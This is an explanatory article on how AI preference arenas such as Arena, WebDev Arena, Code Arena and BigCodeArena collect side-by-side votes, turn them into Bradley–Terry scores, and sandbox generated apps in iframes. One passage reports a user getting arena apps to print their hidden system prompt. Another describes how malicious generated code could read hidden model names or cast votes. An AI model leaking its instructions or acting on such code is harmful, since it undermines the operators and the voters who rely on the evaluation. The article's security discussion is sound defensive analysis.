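# Pairwise preference arenas: how side-by-side votes on AI outputs are collected and how reliable they are

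## What is a preference arena, and how do its votes become a ranking?

A preference arena is a service where people compare two AI outputs for the same request, without knowing which models made them, and vote for the better one. The operator combines the votes to rank the models. Each comparison is called a battle and consists of one prompt (the user's request), two hidden models, their two outputs and possibly a vote. The recorded result of a vote is called a preference label. AI companies use these labels as training data as well as for ranking.

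The best-known arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. It ranks models that write text, search the web, generate images and video, and build working web pages. Text is the simplest case, and most of its arithmetic also applies to the others.

### One battle

A user of Arena types a request into an empty box. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out the method, explains that the platform has no preset prompts so that requests will be varied and resemble real use. The software draws two models from its pool and sends both the same prompt. The answers appear side by side, with Model A on the left and Model B on the right. The user then votes that A is better, B is better, they tie, or both are bad. Someone who cannot decide can send a follow-up message to the same two models before voting. In the current version, according to Arena's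 *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the models' names appear after the vote, and the software draws new models for the next prompt.

The names stay hidden until then because voters may favor an answer if they know it came from a famous company. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count toward the ranking. People can also choose two named models to compare, but those votes don't affect the scores. An answer can still reveal which model wrote it, for example by mentioning the company that trained the model, so Chiang and colleagues used a keyword filter to remove conversations containing model or company names.

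Some voters favour one side of the screen regardless of which answer appears there, so an arena has to assign models to sides at random. Each model then gets the favoured side about half the time, and the bias adds noise to the results without helping any particular model. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that votes in these battles favoured the left-hand answer, as well as models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to its ranking formula to account for each bias, and in May 2026 it began to count these votes.

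Arenas ask voters to compare two answers because people grade differently. One person may give a seven out of ten to an answer that another would give a nine, and Chiang and colleagues doubted that a large crowd could be held to one grading standard. A harsh grader and a generous one can still agree on which of two answers is better. Comparing is also less work than grading, which matters because voters are unpaid. LMArena, as the company behind the site was called before 2026, tells users that they need not vote if they are unsure. However, a vote does not record how much better the winner was, so a narrow preference and an overwhelming one produce the same label.

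### From Chatbot Arena to Arena

Researchers at UC Berkeley, with colleagues at Stanford and UC San Diego, began collecting votes in April 2023. They were unhappy with the usual way of testing language models, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Such questions can leak into a model's training data and cover little of what people actually ask chatbots, and many open-ended requests have no single correct answer. A site where users bring their own questions avoids such leaks because the questions are always new.

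By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models, or roughly 8,000 votes per model. About 77% of the conversations were in English. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, and listed this as a limitation. They also had graduate students judge a sample of battles again, and the students broadly agreed with the crowd.

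The project became a company in 2025. According to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*, it changed its name from LMArena to Arena in 2026, when its scope had grown beyond language models. In June 2026 its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that it had collected more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, with over 10 million visitors a month. That is about 340 times the vote count of January 2024, and one vote for every eight or nine conversations, though many of those were chats with a single model, which don't involve a vote. A news report of the same day, Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, gives "more than 10 million" votes, probably by confusing votes with monthly visitors.

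### The Bradley–Terry model and the arena score

The obvious way to rank models would be by the share of battles each one wins. But that share depends on the opposition. A model that wins 60% of its battles against weak opponents may be worse than one that wins 50% against strong ones. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that gives every competitor one strength and derives from any two strengths the chance that one beats the other. If A has strength p and B has strength q, then

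chance that A beats B = p / (p + q)

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 2, A wins 3 times in 5, or 60%. Strengths of 30 and 20 give the same result, since only the ratio matters.

Ratios are awkward to read off a table, so Arena reports the logarithm of the strength, stretched to look like a chess rating. This is the arena score. If a and b are the two scores,

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

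A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 that the higher-rated model wins. The gap is 400 × log10(odds), so a 60% win rate, or odds of 1.5, means a gap of about 70 points. A 30-point gap gives odds of 1.19, so the higher-rated model wins about 54% of the time.

| Gap in arena score | Higher-scored model wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 30 | 54.3% |
| 70 | 59.9% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
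| 400 | 90.9% |

Technical papers mostly write the formula with e in place of 10. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil multiply the fitted strengths by 400 and add 1,000, a cosmetic step that puts the numbers in the range of chess ratings. The factor of 400 is for strengths fitted with base 10, and the equivalent for strengths fitted with e is 400 / ln 10, or about 174.

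The operator estimates the models' strengths from the votes. For any set of scores, the formula gives the probability of each vote cast, and the estimate is the set that makes the whole record of votes most probable. With two models, this reproduces the observed win rate. With more, it also allows comparisons between models that have never been paired. Suppose A beats B in 60% of battles, and B beats C in 60%. The odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), so A should beat C 69% of the time, a gap of 141 points. If A and C are then paired and A wins only 60%, no set of scores fits all three results exactly, and the estimate is a compromise.

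At first, Chatbot Arena published Elo scores, the system used in chess. Elo uses the same curve as Bradley–Terry but updates both players' scores after each game, so recent games count more. That suits players whose skill changes. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe both a benefit and a drawback of such running scores, which follow a changing stream of data but do not converge on a fixed value. A fit to all the votes at once does converge when there is a fixed value to find, and Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley–Terry because it is better for statistical estimation.

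### Ties, and which models meet

The formula allows only a win or a loss, but voters can also choose a tie or "both are bad." *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Chiang and colleagues counted a tie as half a win and half a loss for each model. Rating code that a user quotes in an online discussion, *Human level representation?*, counted "both are bad" votes the same way, so a vote that two answers were useless had the same effect on the scores as a tie between two excellent ones.

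Counting a tie as half a win for each model narrows the rating gap between models. If 100 votes include 45 for A, 30 for B and 25 ties, A scores 57.5 out of 100, which gives it a lead of about 53 rating points. If ties are excluded, A has won 60% of the 75 remaining votes and leads by about 70 points. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so gaps on two leaderboards are comparable only if both treat ties the same way.

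Statisticians have proposed formulas that give ties their own probability. In one, the voter declares a tie whenever the difference between the two outputs falls below some threshold. Ameli and colleagues applied two classic formulas of this kind to Chatbot Arena's data and found errors above 10% on the tie outcomes. They attributed the errors to each formula's use of a single tie setting for every pair of models. When they let the setting differ from pair to pair, the error in fitting ties fell by two orders of magnitude, and the predictions of wins and losses improved by a similar amount. The problem does not arise in the battles that Arena opens inside one-model chats, because Arena discards the battles that users skip and every remaining vote picks a winner.

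Some pairs of models meet more often than others because a vote between a strong model and a very weak one has a nearly certain result and adds little information. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a vote is proportional to the win chance times the loss chance. This product is 0.25 for equal models and 0.083 for models 400 points apart, so a vote on the lopsided pair gives a third as much information. Chiang and colleagues steered votes toward close pairs, then tested a rule that favours the pair whose margin of error would shrink most with one more vote. In a simulation based on real scores, the rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates of all pairs to a set precision, while random pairing needed 6,800. The difference was slight for estimating the scores themselves, which took 16,400 votes with the rule and 17,200 with random pairing.

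As of April 2026, Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, states that public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with extra battles for new models and those near the top of the ranking. Every battle includes at least one public model, and the other may be an unreleased model being tested. Arena corrects for the uneven sampling by weighting votes, so if one pair of models meets four times as often as another, each of its votes counts a quarter as much.

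This weighting matters because the Bradley–Terry formula describes voters only approximately. Without the weights, a model that does unusually well against one rival would gain from meeting that rival often. If the formula were exact, any mix of opponents would lead to the same scores in the long run. The weights don't correct other imbalances, such as which people vote and what they ask about.

### How many votes a ranking needs

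A score calculated from votes has a margin of error. If two equally good models meet directly, each should win about half of 1,000 decisive votes. The standard error of that share is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000, or 1.6 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 3.1 percentage points. A share of 53.1% corresponds to a gap of about 22 points on the arena scale, so two equally good models can end up 20 points apart after 1,000 votes.

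For two equal models, the margin of error is roughly 681 divided by the square root of the number of votes. Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many votes, and a margin of ±5 takes about 18,600.

Arena lists a model after at least 1,000 votes, and typically more. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), the weekly summary of a Chinese technology news site, reports the following top ten on Arena's text leaderboard for the last full week of November 2026. The word in brackets is the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

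| Rank | Model | Maker | Arena score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1527 ±10 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1520 ±5 | 28,856 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | Google | 1512 ±8 | 5,611 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1512 ±6 | 17,102 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1507 ±6 | 18,959 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | Anthropic | 1504 ±4 | 45,277 |
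| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | Anthropic | 1503 ±3 | 84,109 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Anthropic | 1502 ±8 | 5,842 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Anthropic | 1502 ±5 | 22,920 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | Anthropic | 1501 ±4 | 64,030 |

The published margins are close to those from the simple rule, even though each model's votes are spread over many opponents and include ties. The rule gives ±10.4 for Gemini 4 Carbon, which has 4,255 votes, and ±2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6, which has 84,109 votes and a published margin of ±3.

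The score differences in the table are small. First and tenth place are 26 points apart, so the top model would win about 54% of its battles with the tenth. A model that entered with the minimum of 1,000 votes would have a margin of nearly 26 points. Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the text leaderboard in February 2026, ranks one place above the much newer Claude Fable 5.2, but their scores differ by only one point and have margins of 3 and 8, so their order is no evidence of which one voters prefer.

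Arena shows this uncertainty by printing a rank spread beside each rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole margin lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose margin reaches above the bottom of its own. Among the ten models listed, Gemini 4 Carbon could rank anywhere from first to fourth, and Gemini 4 Neon, listed third, could rank anywhere from first to tenth.

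Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. This is cautious, because the margin on the difference between two scores is smaller than the sum of their margins. If the errors are independent, it is the square root of the sum of their squares. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Muse Wonder by 15 points with a margin of about 12 on the difference, so Carbon is probably ahead even though the two intervals touch. Some caution is justified, however, because a leaderboard has dozens of models, and if each interval is right 95% of the time, one or two in thirty will miss the true score by chance. Chiang and colleagues calculated wider intervals meant to hold for all models at once, and said that a ranking strictly requires them.

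Scores from different leaderboards are not comparable. In the same week, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1507 on the text leaderboard and, at a higher reasoning setting, 1820 on the web development leaderboard. The formula determines only the differences between models that voters compared with each other, so the 313-point gap between those two scores has no meaning.

### The same votes as training data

Votes also help train models. Arena says in *How It Works* that it shares some user feedback with developers to help them build better models, and under its policy, developers testing unreleased models receive conversation data from the tests. Some data is public. Chiang and colleagues promised to release 100,000 votes, and the worked example in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's public version of its ranking code, uses a later public dataset whose name gives its size as 140,000.

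Training needs a score for each output, while a ranking needs only one per model. The score for each output comes from a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a number. Developers train it on preference labels so that the outputs people chose get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. The usual method uses the Bradley–Terry curve but assigns strengths to outputs instead of models. If two outputs have rewards r and s, the predicted chance that a voter picks the first is 1 / (1 + e^(s − r)), so rewards of 2 and 1 give 73%. Each vote nudges the network toward predicting the voter's choice. Once the reward model predicts votes well, developers can use it to train a chatbot. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

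Bad votes do more damage in training than in a ranking. The more unexpected a vote is, the further it moves the rewards. In the example, a vote for the second output moves them 2.7 times as far as a vote for the first, and careless votes will often be unexpected. A habit that voters share moves some models up or down a leaderboard by a few points, but in training it becomes part of what the chatbot learns to produce.

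### What the formula takes for granted

Turning votes into one score per model rests on assumptions about models and voters, and the error margins say nothing about whether these hold.

One assumption behind the ranking is that each model has a single strength, whatever the request. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues found large departures from this. They took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had an AI judge compare GPT-4 with Llama 2, an open model from Meta. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53.3% of those on film recommendations, which correspond to leads of about 585 and 23 points on the arena scale. With 30 prompts per topic, the numbers are rough, but sampling error cannot explain a difference that large. An overall score is therefore an average over whatever users happened to ask, and it can change when the requests change, even if the models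 stay the same. Arena warned of small shifts when it began counting battles that start inside one-model chats, whose prompts are longer and harder and include more coding. Separate leaderboards for topics, and one for the 5.5% of prompts that Arena classes as expert-level, partly address this problem, but each has fewer votes and so wider margins of error.

The margins also treat votes as independent, but votes from one person are correlated because they reflect the same tastes and habits. Suppose 10 people cast 100 votes each, and any two votes from the same person have a correlation of 0.05. The standard correction for clustered data divides the count by 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95. The thousand votes then carry about as much information as 168 independent votes, and the margin grows from ±22 points to ±53. Chatbot Arena had far less clustering in January 2024, with about 2.7 conversations per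 user, but that average doesn't show how many votes the heaviest users cast. Chiang and colleagues manually identified 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" repeated a hundred times. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from people whose voting pattern is statistically abnormal.

The most important assumption is that voters judged the outputs. If some didn't, the harm depends on what they did instead. For example, if A would win 60% of its battles against B when every voter judges the outputs, A leads by 70 points. If a fifth of voters choose at random instead, A wins 58% and its lead shrinks to 56 points. A still ranks above B, and more votes make that order clearer. But if that fifth always pick the longer answer, and B's answers are always longer, A wins only 48% and falls 14 points behind. More votes then only make the wrong order look more certain.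 Arena's style control adjusts for length and formatting by adding them to the formula as separate terms, but this works only for biases that someone has thought to measure.

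## How does an arena show a voter two generated programs?

To show a voter two programs, an arena has to turn each model's code into something that runs, isolate that code from the arena's servers and the voter's account, and fit both running programs on one screen. A failure at any of these steps can decide the vote, so the score partly reflects the arena's own software. WebDev Arena, which the Chatbot Arena team launched in December 2024 to compare models at building web apps, is the best-documented case.

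### From a prompt to two running apps

Suppose a visitor to WebDev Arena types "Build a simple chess game," an example from Arena's account of the system. Two anonymous models receive the request along with a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the visitor doesn't see. Under these instructions, each model must write one React component in a single file. React is a JavaScript library for building interactive pages out of parts called components.

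Each model replies in JSON, a standard text format for data, using a fixed set of fields. One field holds the game's code. Others hold a plan, a title, the names of any extra software packages the game needs, the command that installs them, and the port, a numbered channel on which the finished app will answer requests. Because every reply has the same fields, the arena's software can find the code and install the right packages.

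WebDev Arena runs each model's app in its own sandbox, which isolates the generated code from everything else. Each sandbox is a small virtual machine, supplied by a company called E2B, that behaves like a separate computer with its own memory and network connection. *How Arena Collaborated with E2B to Build LLM Web Development Evals* (Tizkova, 2025), an article on E2B's own site, gives a start-up time of about 150 milliseconds and quotes an Arena engineer as saying that over 50,000 users had started more than 230,000 sandboxes.

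The sandbox contains a starter project in Next.js, a framework that turns React components into a complete website. The software adds the model's file to the project, installs the extra packages (a library of chess rules, for example) and builds the app. During the build, a compiler translates the model's TypeScript, a stricter form of JavaScript, into code that a browser can run. A misspelled package name or an inconsistency in the code can stop the process. Otherwise, each game gets its own web address, and the arena's page displays the two side by side. The visitor can move the pieces in both games and then vote.

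### Why each app sits in an iframe

The arena's page displays each game in an iframe, a frame that shows one web page inside another. In *WebDev Arena*, the programmer Simon Willison, who tried the system soon after its launch, describes two such frames with the apps running on E2B's sandboxes.

A framed page looks like part of the page around it, but the browser treats it as a separate document. A document's origin is the combination of its protocol, host name and port. The same-origin policy stops a script from one origin from reading the contents, cookies or stored data of a page from another. The chess games come from the sandboxes' hosts and the voting page comes from the arena's, so the policy keeps them apart. Without it, a faulty or malicious app could search the arena's page for the hidden model names, use the visitor's login, press the vote button or interfere with the rival game.

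A web app runs in two places, so the virtual machine and the iframe protect different things. The build and the server run in the virtual machine, which isolates them from the arena's servers and from the other model's app. The finished React code runs mostly in the voter's browser, where only the browser's rules restrict what it can do.

Those rules depend on where the framed page comes from. If an operator writes generated HTML directly into a frame on its own page, rather than serving it from another host, the frame takes on the arena's origin and the rules no longer separate it from the arena's page. The operator then has to set the iframe's sandbox attribute, which can give the framed page its own origin and block actions such as opening new windows.

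Neither layer stops an app from showing a fake login form and sending whatever the visitor types elsewhere. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, who built a similar arena on E2B's sandboxes, write in *BigCodeArena* (2025) that they cannot fully rule out malicious or harmful generated code. The barrier also prevents the arena's page from detecting clicks, scrolling or errors inside the frame unless the framed app contains a script that reports them.

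### Build failures and "both bad" votes

Arena reports that 18% of WebDev Arena votes were "both bad," often because packages would not install, the code had compiler errors, or an app did not keep track of its data correctly. Some models imported libraries that did not exist. One older model, Llama 3.1, was the main source of broken code.

About 26% of WebDev Arena's votes were ties of some kind, compared with 35% in Chatbot Arena. If the 18% is part of that 26%, only about 8% of votes were true ties between two acceptable apps. Arena's team concluded that web apps are much easier to tell apart than chat answers.

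When only one of the two programs fails, the model that wrote it clearly loses, and such failures can outweigh a large difference in quality. Suppose model A's chess game would beat model B's 70% of the time when both run, a lead of 147 rating points. If A's app fails to build one time in five and B's never does, A wins only 56% of battles and its lead falls to 42 points. These failures matter to a user who wants a chess game. But whether an app builds also depends on the arena's installed packages, its framework version and the number of attempts it gives the model, so the same model could score differently in an arena with another setup.

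### The cost of a required format

WebDev Arena's team tested one part of this setup directly. It entered several models twice, once with the JSON form and once writing code freely, and compared their scores. The models included OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and some of Google's Gemini models. Arena found that every model scored higher without the form, by between 13 and 89 points, and that the differences were statistically significant. Gemini gained the most. (The article calls a gain of 16 points for o3-mini the smallest, which does not match its own lower figure of 13.)

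With a gain of 13 points, the free version would beat the constrained one about 52% of the time, and with a gain of 89 points, about 62% of the time. An 89-point difference is more than three times the gap between first and tenth place on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026, and it came from a requirement that no visitor had asked for. The ranking depends more on how unevenly the requirement affects models than on how large the effect is. If it had lowered every model's score by 50 points, their order would have stayed the same, but a model that loses 89 points can fall behind one that loses 13.

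The experiment shows that the form lowered scores but not why. Models may have made more errors because code inside a JSON field needs a backslash before every quotation mark and at every line break. For models that could not produce the form themselves, the arena had a small OpenAI model copy the finished code into it, and that model may have introduced or repaired mistakes.

### What a fixed framework leaves out

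The system prompt narrowed the test further by requiring TypeScript and Tailwind, a toolkit for styling pages. It also barred models from editing the project's list of packages and required them to use grey boxes in place of images. When Willison asked for a tool with "No React, just HTML + CSS + JavaScript," both models built React apps anyway. He described the leaderboard as really a benchmark of React, TypeScript and Tailwind.

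This arena could not measure a model's skill at plain HTML or at Vue, an alternative to React. It also could not measure how well a model organises a large project, because everything had to fit in one file. Arena acknowledges both limits and adds that programmers do not normally work in a single file.

Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, a page on the benchmark, confirms that every model received the same system prompt. The same instructions can still suit one model better than another, as the format experiment showed. Design Arena, a separate arena for generated websites, images and other visual work, instead keeps its system prompts as bare as possible, according to grace77, one of its founders, in *Launch HN*, the post that introduced the service to programmers. That leaves more choices to the model, but voters may then compare apps built with very different tools.

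### Code Arena: agents that build in steps

In WebDev Arena, models wrote each program in one attempt, without feedback on whether it worked. Its successor, Code Arena, took over the web development leaderboard on November 12, 2025. It lets models work as agents, using the result of each action to choose the next. According to LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, a model can create, read and edit files and run commands, so it can revise its work before the vote.

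For a chess game, a model might put the board in one file and the rules in another, then go back to the first to fix how the pieces move. The system logs each action and saves a version of the project after each one. It also stores copies of the app so that people can return to a session or share it by link. With each vote, it records the model version, the response time and the environment. If a model's score changes unexpectedly, the operator can look at what voters saw, which would be difficult with only the prompt and the vote.

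Letting a model react to errors can have a large effect. *3DCodeBench* (Gao, Shu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write scripts for Blender, a 3D modelling program. When a script failed, the model received its code and the error message and could try again up to twice. The table shows the share of 212 objects, each described in words, for which the script ran and produced a shape.

| Model | First attempt | Within three attempts |
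|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.3% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.5% | 100% |

About 90% of the first failures came from commands that did not match the current version of Blender, and an error message makes these easy to correct. But some of the improvement came from luck. For another model, Gemini 3 Flash, 34 of the 67 recovered scripts came from simply trying again and 33 from using the error message. The four models' success rates were 51 points apart on the first attempt and 9 points apart by the third, so a one-attempt rule can exaggerate the differences between models. These numbers are for Blender scripts, not web apps, so they do not carry over to Code Arena.

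LMArena did not carry any WebDev Arena votes over to the Code Arena leaderboard because the two systems had different environments and scoring. By June 19, 2026, the new web development leaderboard had 391,241 votes on 90 models (Arena, 2026). LMArena also says it measures how each interface change affects voting and corrects for it before updating the leaderboard, but the launch post gives no results from these checks.

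Arena analysed more than 250,000 Code Arena prompts in May 2026 and found that users had moved from requesting single pages to requesting applications with many files. One example is again a chess game, but the user wants it to highlight legal moves, detect checkmate, list past moves and offer a computer opponent. A voter has to play for a while to find out whether such a game works. Since February 2026, Arena has also ranked single-page HTML projects and multi-file React projects separately.

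In July 2026, Code Arena added full-stack apps, which have a server and a database behind the visible page. According to Arena, models can now run any command in the sandbox and search the web, and users can ask for apps with logins, saved data and connections to outside services. Connecting to an outside service usually requires a secret key. An iframe isolates the generated app from the arena's page, but it cannot protect a key that the user gives the app.

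Apps like these have several pages, and a single preview may show only the first. According to Arena's help page, the preview of a full-stack app has a menu listing its pages. The voting buttons appear only after the user has previewed both apps, though a brief look at each is enough.

An agent also needs a harness, the software that gives a model its tools, passes back the results and controls when the model stops. Arena's changelog labels some OpenAI models "codex-harness," after Codex, the company's coding agent. Arena added GPT-5.6 Sol to Code Arena with that label on July 10, 2026, and without it on July 31, at the same reasoning setting. Both entries use the same model, so a difference between their scores would come largely from the harness.

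The software around a model can matter a great deal. Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega's *UI-Bench* (2025) compared ten commercial app-building tools by having 194 professionals, including designers and web developers, choose which of two websites they would rather deliver to a client. The tools' win rates ranged from 38.9% to 67.5%, even though several of them probably used the same underlying models. Jung and colleagues attribute the spread to how the tools handle prompts, templates and images, but they did not test this by changing one factor at a time. One tool came second even though it accepted only short prompts and had to work from summaries of the tasks, each at most 500 characters long.

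### BigCodeArena: eight environments and editable code

BigCodeArena, which Zhuo and colleagues opened in February 2025, supports ten programming languages and eight environments. Models can build web pages with or without React or Vue, games in PyGame, and data apps in the Python tools Streamlit or Gradio. They can also draw diagrams in Mermaid or write ordinary programs that print their results.

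The software extracts the code from each model's answer, installs the packages it needs and runs it in a sandbox. It shows the results only when both are ready, so that voters do not reward the faster model. A voter can then edit the code or the list of packages and run the program again. For example, if a chess game fails because one package is missing, the voter can add it and see whether the rest works. This lets the voter learn more about the code, but it makes the vote harder to interpret, since the voter may be judging a repaired program instead of the one the model wrote.

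The freedom to choose a framework can also skew votes. One model may write the chess game in PyGame and the other in React, and the voter may simply prefer how React apps look. Zhuo and colleagues checked for this by calculating the ranking three times: with all votes, with only battles where both programs used the same environment, and with only battles where both used the same language. The order was broadly stable, and OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini led in all three, although GPT-4o did slightly worse when the languages matched. The check could miss smaller effects because some models had only about 700 votes, which means a margin of roughly ±26 points even before unmatched battles were removed.

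In five months the site recorded 14,123 conversations from more than 500 IP addresses. The researchers kept 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two exchanges and in which the code had run. Voters could also say which output was better on particular points such as correctness, efficiency or design. Most of the AI judges that the team tested agreed with voters more often when they were given the results of running the code.

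### Two programs on one screen

A program that runs perfectly can still look worse inside an arena than in its own window. There is less evidence on this than on build failures, because the browser behaviour is certain but its effect on votes is mostly unmeasured.

Showing two web apps side by side can change their layout, because many pages rearrange themselves to fit the width of their iframe. On a laptop screen 1,440 pixels wide, each frame gets at most 720 pixels. Tailwind's standard settings for medium-sized screens begin at 768 pixels, so a chess app that uses them to place the move list beside the board would put the list underneath instead. The voter would be comparing the mobile version of the app without knowing it. If one model designed mainly for wide screens and the other for phones, the second would have an advantage that could disappear in a full window.

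The narrower layout also pushes more of the page below the fold, where visitors have to scroll to see it. Jung and colleagues required their experts to view each website in full-screen mode before voting, so that nobody judged a page by its opening section alone. They did not collect votes without this rule, so its effect is unknown.

A game shown in a frame receives key presses only after the player has clicked inside the frame, so a voter who presses the arrow keys too soon may conclude that the controls are broken. One user, whose prompt grace77 quoted, seems to have anticipated such problems and asked for an Asteroids game that plays itself, starts without a click and works at 500 by 500 pixels. An iframe's sandbox attribute can also block access to browser storage, so an app that uses it, such as a game that saves high scores, may stop with an error even though it would run normally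 in its own tab.

Slow loading can also look like failure. Gao and colleagues run 3DCodeArena, an arena for their Blender models, where a large model can take several seconds to appear. They remind voters to wait until both models have loaded, to rotate each one and to judge only its shape. In pilot runs, they found that these rules materially affected the quality of votes, but they do not say by how much.

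### Signs of which model made the app

Hiding the models' names is harder when the output is a program. A website's address can reveal its maker, especially if a commercial tool hosts the site, so Jung and colleagues removed identifying details from the addresses in their frames. In arenas that let voters read the code, a comment or package name may contain the company's name. An app can also display the instructions the model received. When Willison asked for a page that showed the full system prompt, both apps printed the same hidden text. A user could similarly ask for a page that shows the model's name, although models do not always identify themselves correctly.

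Since January 2026, Arena has applied its filter against identity leaks more consistently across all votes. But a search for names would not catch a recognisable style. Jung and colleagues noticed that some of the lower-ranked tools kept reusing templates with similar card grids and generic blue buttons. A commenter on the *Launch HN* post complained that every AI-made design had the same purple gradients, rounded corners and typeface.

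These observations show that styles recur, but not that voters can match a style to a model. The commenter thought that AI designs all looked alike, which would make it harder to tell models apart. A frequent voter who sees the models' names after each battle could still learn to recognise a few of them. The risk is greatest when a company's staff or fans know what its output usually looks like.

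### 3D models and the viewer's settings

The display matters even more when the output has no fixed appearance. A 3D model, for example, looks different depending on the lighting, camera angle and rendering software, all of which the arena chooses.

*3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) describes an arena for models that turn a picture into a 3D object, with 123,243 votes from 8,096 users. Voters can rotate and zoom each object and switch to a wireframe view, which shows its underlying structure. Some objects are meshes, which are surfaces made of small polygons, and others are Gaussian splats, which are clouds of soft coloured blobs that blend into an image. The site draws the two formats with different software. Meshes receive simulated lighting, which produces shadows, while splats appear without it and look brighter and more vivid.

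One system, TRELLIS, competed in both formats with the same underlying model. Its splat version scored 78 points higher than its mesh version, enough to win about 61% of battles between them. Ebert attributes the whole gap to how the two look when displayed, but some of it could come from detail lost in turning an object into a mesh.

Across all the models, splats led meshes by an average of only 16.6 points, but this is weak evidence about the format because it is based on three splat models, whose scores ranged from 1100 to 1405. The best two ranked first and second, while the third had more votes than both together and pulled the average down.

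3DCodeArena controls the display more tightly. Gao and colleagues give every object the same grey material, so that colour cannot affect the vote, and set the camera automatically to fit each object's size. They also draw both sides of every polygon. Many 3D viewers draw only the front, so a polygon that faces the wrong way looks like a hole. Drawing both sides keeps these holes from distracting voters, but it also hides a defect that could matter to someone who wanted to use the object in a game.

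A third approach, in *3DGen-Bench* (2025), replaces the interactive viewer with three videos that circle the object. One shows its colours, one its bare shape, and one the direction each part of its surface faces. Every voter sees the same angles, but nobody can look more closely at a suspicious spot. Arena has also had to make such choices since it launched a 3D leaderboard inside Code Arena on November 24, 2026, according to its blog.

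3DCodeArena also shows only scripts that ran successfully. That probably helps explain why just 8% of its votes were "both bad," although its task differs from WebDev Arena's in other ways. But it also means that a model never loses a vote because its script failed. When working from a description, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote scripts that ran on 41% of first attempts, compared with 92.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, but both are judged only on the scripts that ran. WebDev Arena's scores combined how often a model's code worked with how good the result was, while 3DCodeArena's scores leave out how often the code worked. Its operators report that rate separately, and a reader choosing a model for 3D work needs both numbers.

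## Does using a program lead to a different verdict than looking at it?

Running generated programs takes an arena far more effort than displaying their code. The argument for running them is that some faults appear only in use, so a voter who reads the code or sees a picture of the opening screen will sometimes choose the wrong program. Individual examples support this, but it is harder to tell whether running programs changes many votes. Most of the evidence comes from automated judges, which are AI models that predict which of two outputs a person would prefer, and there are few experiments on voters themselves.

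*Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), Baidu's test of generated websites, describes a Super Mario game written by Claude Opus 4.7. An AI evaluator that had not yet played the game gave it 8.0 for functionality, because the code contained everything the request asked for. Then an agent played it and found that Mario's jump was too short to clear the first gap. The evaluator lowered its score to 7.0, a mild deduction given that the player cannot get past that gap. To notice the problem from the code, a reader would have to work out the arc of the jump and compare it with the width of the gap, and a screenshot of the opening screen would not show it.

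Other faults are much easier to find. Zhuo and colleagues show two versions of a photo gallery whose code looks equally plausible, but only one produces a proper grid of pictures when run, and a single screenshot is enough to show the difference. Going from code to a screenshot is therefore a separate step from going from a screenshot to actual use, and a study of one step provides little evidence about the other.

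### Judges that see the result

The votes from BigCodeArena can be used to test the first step. Zhuo and colleagues gave 15 AI models the users' requests and the two final answers from 4,731 battles, and asked each model to choose A, B or a tie, with "both bad" counted as a tie. Each model judged the battles once with the code alone and once with the results of running it, which could be printed text or a screenshot of a page, game or chart. The table shows how often some of these models matched the human vote. Random guessing would match a third of the time.

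| Judge | Code only | Code and results | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% | +7.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.3% | 64.5% | +6.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7% | 64.1% | +4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% | +9.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 55.9% | 48.0% | −7.9 |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% | −10.5 |

Thirteen of the 15 judges improved, by about 5 points on average. The two that got worse are both versions of InternVL3, an open model, and they seem to have trouble with pictures. Both improved on problem-solving tasks, where a program mostly prints text, but the larger one got worse on everything else, including a 17-point drop on web design.

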